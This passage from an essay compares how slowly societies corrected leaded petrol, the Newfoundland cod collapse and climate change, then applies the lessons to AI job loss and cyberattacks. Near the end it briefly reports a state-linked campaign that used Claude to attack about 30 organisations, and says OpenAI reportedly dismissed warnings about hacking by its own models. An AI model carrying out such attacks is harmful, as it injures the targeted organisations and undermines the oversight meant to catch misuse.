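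The challenge came from outside the field. The geochemist Clair Patterson, who had dated the Earth by measuring lead in meteorites, kept finding contamination in his samples. In 1965 he argued that ordinary Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman showed that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests, though none had obvious symptoms.

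By then the United States had begun to cut lead in petrol for a partly unrelated reason. New cars had catalytic converters to reduce smog, and lead ruins the converters. As sales of leaded petrol fell between 1976 and 1980, the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. The United States ended sales for ordinary cars in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that the worldwide phase-out prevents 1.2 million early deaths a year.

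Refiners could have used alcohol or further processing all along to raise the quality of petrol, but the companies that held the lead patents would have earned nothing from that. Children were harmed most and had no say. A 2022 study estimated that lead, mainly from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 per person. Ending the exposure does not restore those points. When doctors used drugs to lower the blood lead of poisoned toddlers in the 1990s, the children's test scores were no better than those of children on a placebo.

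The correction lag understates this failure because it starts only when good evidence appears, and the industry's control of the research helped delay that evidence for decades.

### Newfoundland cod

Cod supported Newfoundland for almost five centuries. Foreign factory ships took enormous catches in the 1960s, and in 1977 Canada claimed control of the waters out to 200 miles. Federal scientists then expected the northern cod, the main stock, to grow quickly.

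Official estimates of the cod stock relied partly on how much trawlers caught per hour. But cod gather in dense shoals, and trawlers with sonar go straight to them. Suppose a stock falls from 1,000 tonnes to 300, and the survivors bunch together in a few places. A trawler may still fill its nets in the same time, so its catch rate may not fall until the last shoals are nearly gone. Fishers in small boats near the coast saw their catches shrink in the 1980s, and in 1986 scientists they had commissioned argued that the official estimates were too high.

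In 1989 the Canadian government's scientists accepted that they had badly overestimated the northern cod stock. Their usual rule implied a quota of about 125,000 tonnes. The minister, who was under pressure to protect jobs, set it at 235,000. When the government closed the fishery in July 1992, the stock's total weight had fallen by well over 90% since the 1960s. Scientists still argue about how much unusually cold water contributed to the decline.

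*In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026) reports that about 30,000 people lost their jobs when the cod fishery closed, the largest layoff in Canadian history. Officials had presented the closure as temporary, but it lasted 32 years. The fish plant in Port Union had employed about 1,000 people, and it employed 200 after it reopened to process shrimp. Many families left for Alberta or Toronto.

The three-year lag was short compared with those for the other harms, but the fish stock was collapsing too quickly for the correction to keep up. Two or three more years of heavy fishing can matter more for a shrinking stock than decades of delay do for a slow-acting pollutant.

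The northern cod has since recovered, at least in part. In June 2026 the government rated it healthy and raised the quota by 55% to about 59,000 tonnes, compared with 266,000 in 1988. Some of the better rating is due to a change in 2023, when scientists revised their model and lowered the threshold below which they call the stock critical. A researcher told Forward that boats take 5–7% of the stock a year. The fishers' union puts the figure at 12% in VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy Zone,’ Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL* (2026). Both figures are below the 20% or so that scientists usually consider sustainable.

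Neighbouring cod stocks have not recovered, though the same government manages them. The cod fishery in the northern Gulf of St Lawrence remains closed. Cod off the south coast are at their lowest level on record (Fagan 2026, *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History*), and *South Coast Cod Stock Deep in Critical Zone* (Ardis 2026) describes the future of that fishery as in question. Crab multiplied after the cod had gone, and in 2025 the province sold $708 million worth of snow crab and $62 million worth of northern cod. Crab replaced much of the lost income, though not in towns like Port Union.

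### Climate change

In 1979 an American scientific panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5–4.5°C. The UN's climate panel issued its first report in 1990, and governments signed a climate treaty two years later. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 bound only rich countries, and the United States never ratified it. Since the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country has set its own target.

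The world is far from meeting those targets. In November 2025 UNEP estimated that greenhouse gas emissions rose 2.3% in 2024 to a record 57.7 billion tonnes, about 50% more than in 1990.

| Measure | UNEP's estimate, November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cut needed by 2035 to stay below 2°C, compared with 2019 | 35% |
| Cut needed by 2035 to return to 1.5°C | 55% |
| Cut if countries carry out all their plans | About 15% |
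| Warming this century if they carry out their plans | 2.3–2.5°C |
| Warming this century under current policies | 2.8°C |

These estimates still counted the American plan, although the United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

But there has been some correction. In 2015 UNEP projected 3–3.5°C of warming. Britain's emissions are less than half what they were in 1990. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s, partly because Germany and then China paid people to install them, and solar power is now often the cheapest source of new electricity. There is still no cheap replacement for the fuel used in steelworks, cement kilns and airliners.

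The incentives to cut greenhouse gas emissions were much weaker than the incentives to protect the ozone layer. Sunstein cites an estimate that the Kyoto Protocol would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it benefits of only $12 billion. Later research suggests that warming does more damage, so the estimate probably understated the treaty's benefits, but politicians had to decide with figures like these. The benefits of a country's cuts go mostly to foreigners and to people not yet born, while its coal miners and drivers bear the cost at once. Oil companies also spent heavily to cast doubt on the science, even though Exxon's own scientists had predicted the warming accurately.

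Delay does more harm here because warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide people have emitted. A country that halves its emissions is still adding to the total, only more slowly. When net emissions reach zero, temperatures should stop rising, but seas will keep rising, and temperatures will stay high for centuries unless people remove carbon dioxide from the air.

### What made the difference

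| Condition | Ozone | Leaded petrol | Northern cod | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Yes, to instruments | Not in any single child | Hidden by misleading catch rates | Mixed with ordinary weather |
| Time from cause to harm | Years to decades | Months to decades | A few years | Decades to centuries |
| Cheap substitute | Soon after the treaty | Yes, but not one the lead companies could profit from | None for fishing towns | For electricity, since the 2010s |
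| Power of those harmed | High | Low | Divided | Low |
| Reversible | Mostly, by about 2066 | Not for those already exposed | Partly, after three decades | Not for centuries |

Ozone is the only one of the four cases with something favourable in nearly every row of the table. Skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens fair-skinned people, many of whom live in the countries that made the chemicals and could ban them. The cod case shows why power alone isn't enough. Fishers had votes and influence with a minister, but they needed both the fish and that year's wages, and closing the fishery took away their wages before it could bring back any fish.

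A substitute did little good while the companies in charge had no reason to sell it. Scientists have tracked carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958, but good measurement has not been enough to correct the problem either. Four well-known cases can't establish how much each condition matters, and someone who chose different cases might weigh the conditions differently. But these four make it unlikely that strong evidence alone brings a quick correction.

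### Mistakes that allow no second try

People often learn by making a mistake, noticing it and doing something else next time. This works if the mistake shows up soon and does little enough harm that they can try again. A cook who oversalts the soup finds out at dinner, but the harm from the lead industry's mistake showed up as lower intelligence in people who had already grown up.

Suppose a new chemical causes a disease in one in a thousand people, 20 years after they are exposed, and a million new people are exposed every year. Nobody falls ill for two decades. Then 1,000 people do, and the government bans the chemical the same day. About 19,000 more people will still get the disease, because they have already been exposed. Even a government that acts immediately on the first evidence can prevent only the cases that later exposure would have caused.

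Irreversible losses justify acting on weaker evidence. Suppose releasing a product a year early brings a gain of 10, with a 10% chance of a harm that a year of testing would reveal. If the harm could be repaired for 30, the expected loss would be 3, and an early release would make sense. If the harm were a permanent loss of 200, the expected loss would be 20, and it would be better to wait, even though the probability of harm is the same.

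Waiting can do permanent harm as well. Approving a drug does not help patients who died while regulators were testing it, and closing the cod fishery emptied villages that never regained their population. The argument supports caution only where going ahead would cause a larger permanent loss than waiting.

### Averted disasters and vanished societies

Any attempt to learn from past cases meets a counting problem, and it distorts the record in both directions.

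Disasters that people avert are easy to forget. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings. In 50 cases people act and prevent the disaster, in 30 the warning was wrong, and in 20 the disaster happens. Someone who counts only the disasters that happened will conclude that 80 of the warnings were false alarms, when 50 of those were correct. This mistake makes societies look worse at correcting themselves than they are, which is part of what Schubert meant by sleepwalk bias. It also weakens the next correction, because people who think the last warning was foolish pay less attention to the new one.

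Voters discourage early correction, because a politician who prevents a disaster has little to show them. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters reward a president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage.

Researchers can sometimes check whether a correction mattered by working out what would have happened without it. A 2009 study led by Paul Newman, a NASA scientist, simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year. In that simulation, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. The result is convincing because the chemistry is well understood, but nobody can simulate a society's politics as reliably.

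Like the short-lived states that left no records, societies that failed completely tend to be left out of the count, so recoveries look more common than they were. The last written news from the Norse settlements in Greenland is of a wedding in 1408, and no one left an account of how the settlements ended. Archaeologists can find some of the missing societies, as they did in Greenland, but the bias remains where few ruins survive.

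Survivorship bias is total for humanity as a whole, because anyone who looks back will find that humanity survived, however great the danger was. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues concluded in 2010 that the historical record can therefore make the worst catastrophes look rarer than they are. Others reply that we would probably have died out already if the world were very dangerous, so our survival is some evidence that the danger was low. The philosopher Teruji Thomas has argued that the record isn't biased in the way Bostrom described. Both sides can accept that past survival is weak evidence about new dangers.

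The two distortions don't cancel out, because forgetting mostly affects moderate dangers that people handled well, while missing societies affect the estimate of total losses. The record is therefore likely to make readers too pessimistic about moderate dangers and too optimistic about total losses.

### Job loss and cyberattacks

If AI is eliminating jobs, the harm is partly visible. Governments publish employment figures every month, but the figures don't show causes, and researchers still disagree about how much of the fall in hiring of young workers comes from AI. In March 2025 New York began asking employers who announce mass layoffs to tick a box if automation was a reason. Over the next few months employers filed hundreds of notices without ticking it. That may mean AI had caused few layoffs, or that no company wanted to be the first to admit it.

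As with leaded petrol, a substitute is available. Firms could use AI to help their staff instead of replacing them, but the layoff trap gives each firm a reason not to.

Those harmed would have more power than children poisoned by lead, since most can vote and many know how to organise. But the people who seem to have lost most so far are beginners whom firms never hired, and they share no workplace or union. If Kulveit and his colleagues are right, workers will also have less power the longer a correction takes. The telephone operators' experience suggests that workers often can't recover a lost career, even if their lost income is replaced. It is not known whether the lag between harm and correction has started, because there is still no agreed evidence of widespread harm.

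Cyberattacks seem better suited to early correction. The harm often follows within days, and attacks are frequent and mostly survivable, so defenders get plenty of practice. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80–90% of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded. The company noticed the campaign in September and spent about ten days investigating and closing accounts, a very quick correction. It could do this because the attackers were using its servers. If they had downloaded a model and run it themselves, no company would have been able to notice.

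This also means that much of the evidence about misuse belongs to the companies that sell the models. Anthropic chose to publish such evidence. OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed internal warnings about hacking by their own models, and with lead, research controlled by the sellers delayed the correction by decades. Independent evaluators could reduce this problem if companies had to give them access.

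Defenders can use AI to find software flaws cheaply, as attackers can, but a repair works only once people install it. In March 2017 Microsoft repaired the flaw that the WannaCry attack later exploited. The attack came 59 days after the repair and spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments because nobody had updated or properly protected their computers. Banks have the money to react quickly, while hospitals and schools often don't, and the firms that sell faulty software seldom pay for the damage. If AI cuts the time attackers need to exploit a flaw from months to hours, defenders who work as fast as before will make some corrections too late. Nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

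Some losses are permanent. In 2020 a hacker who had stolen the records of a Finnish psychotherapy company, Vastaamo, demanded money from thousands of its patients and put their therapists' notes online. A court sent him to prison in 2024, but the notes cannot be made private again. Weaknesses in encryption, like those that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026, can cause the same problem. If a weakness let someone read encrypted messages, switching to a better method would protect new messages but not the ones an eavesdropper had already copied.
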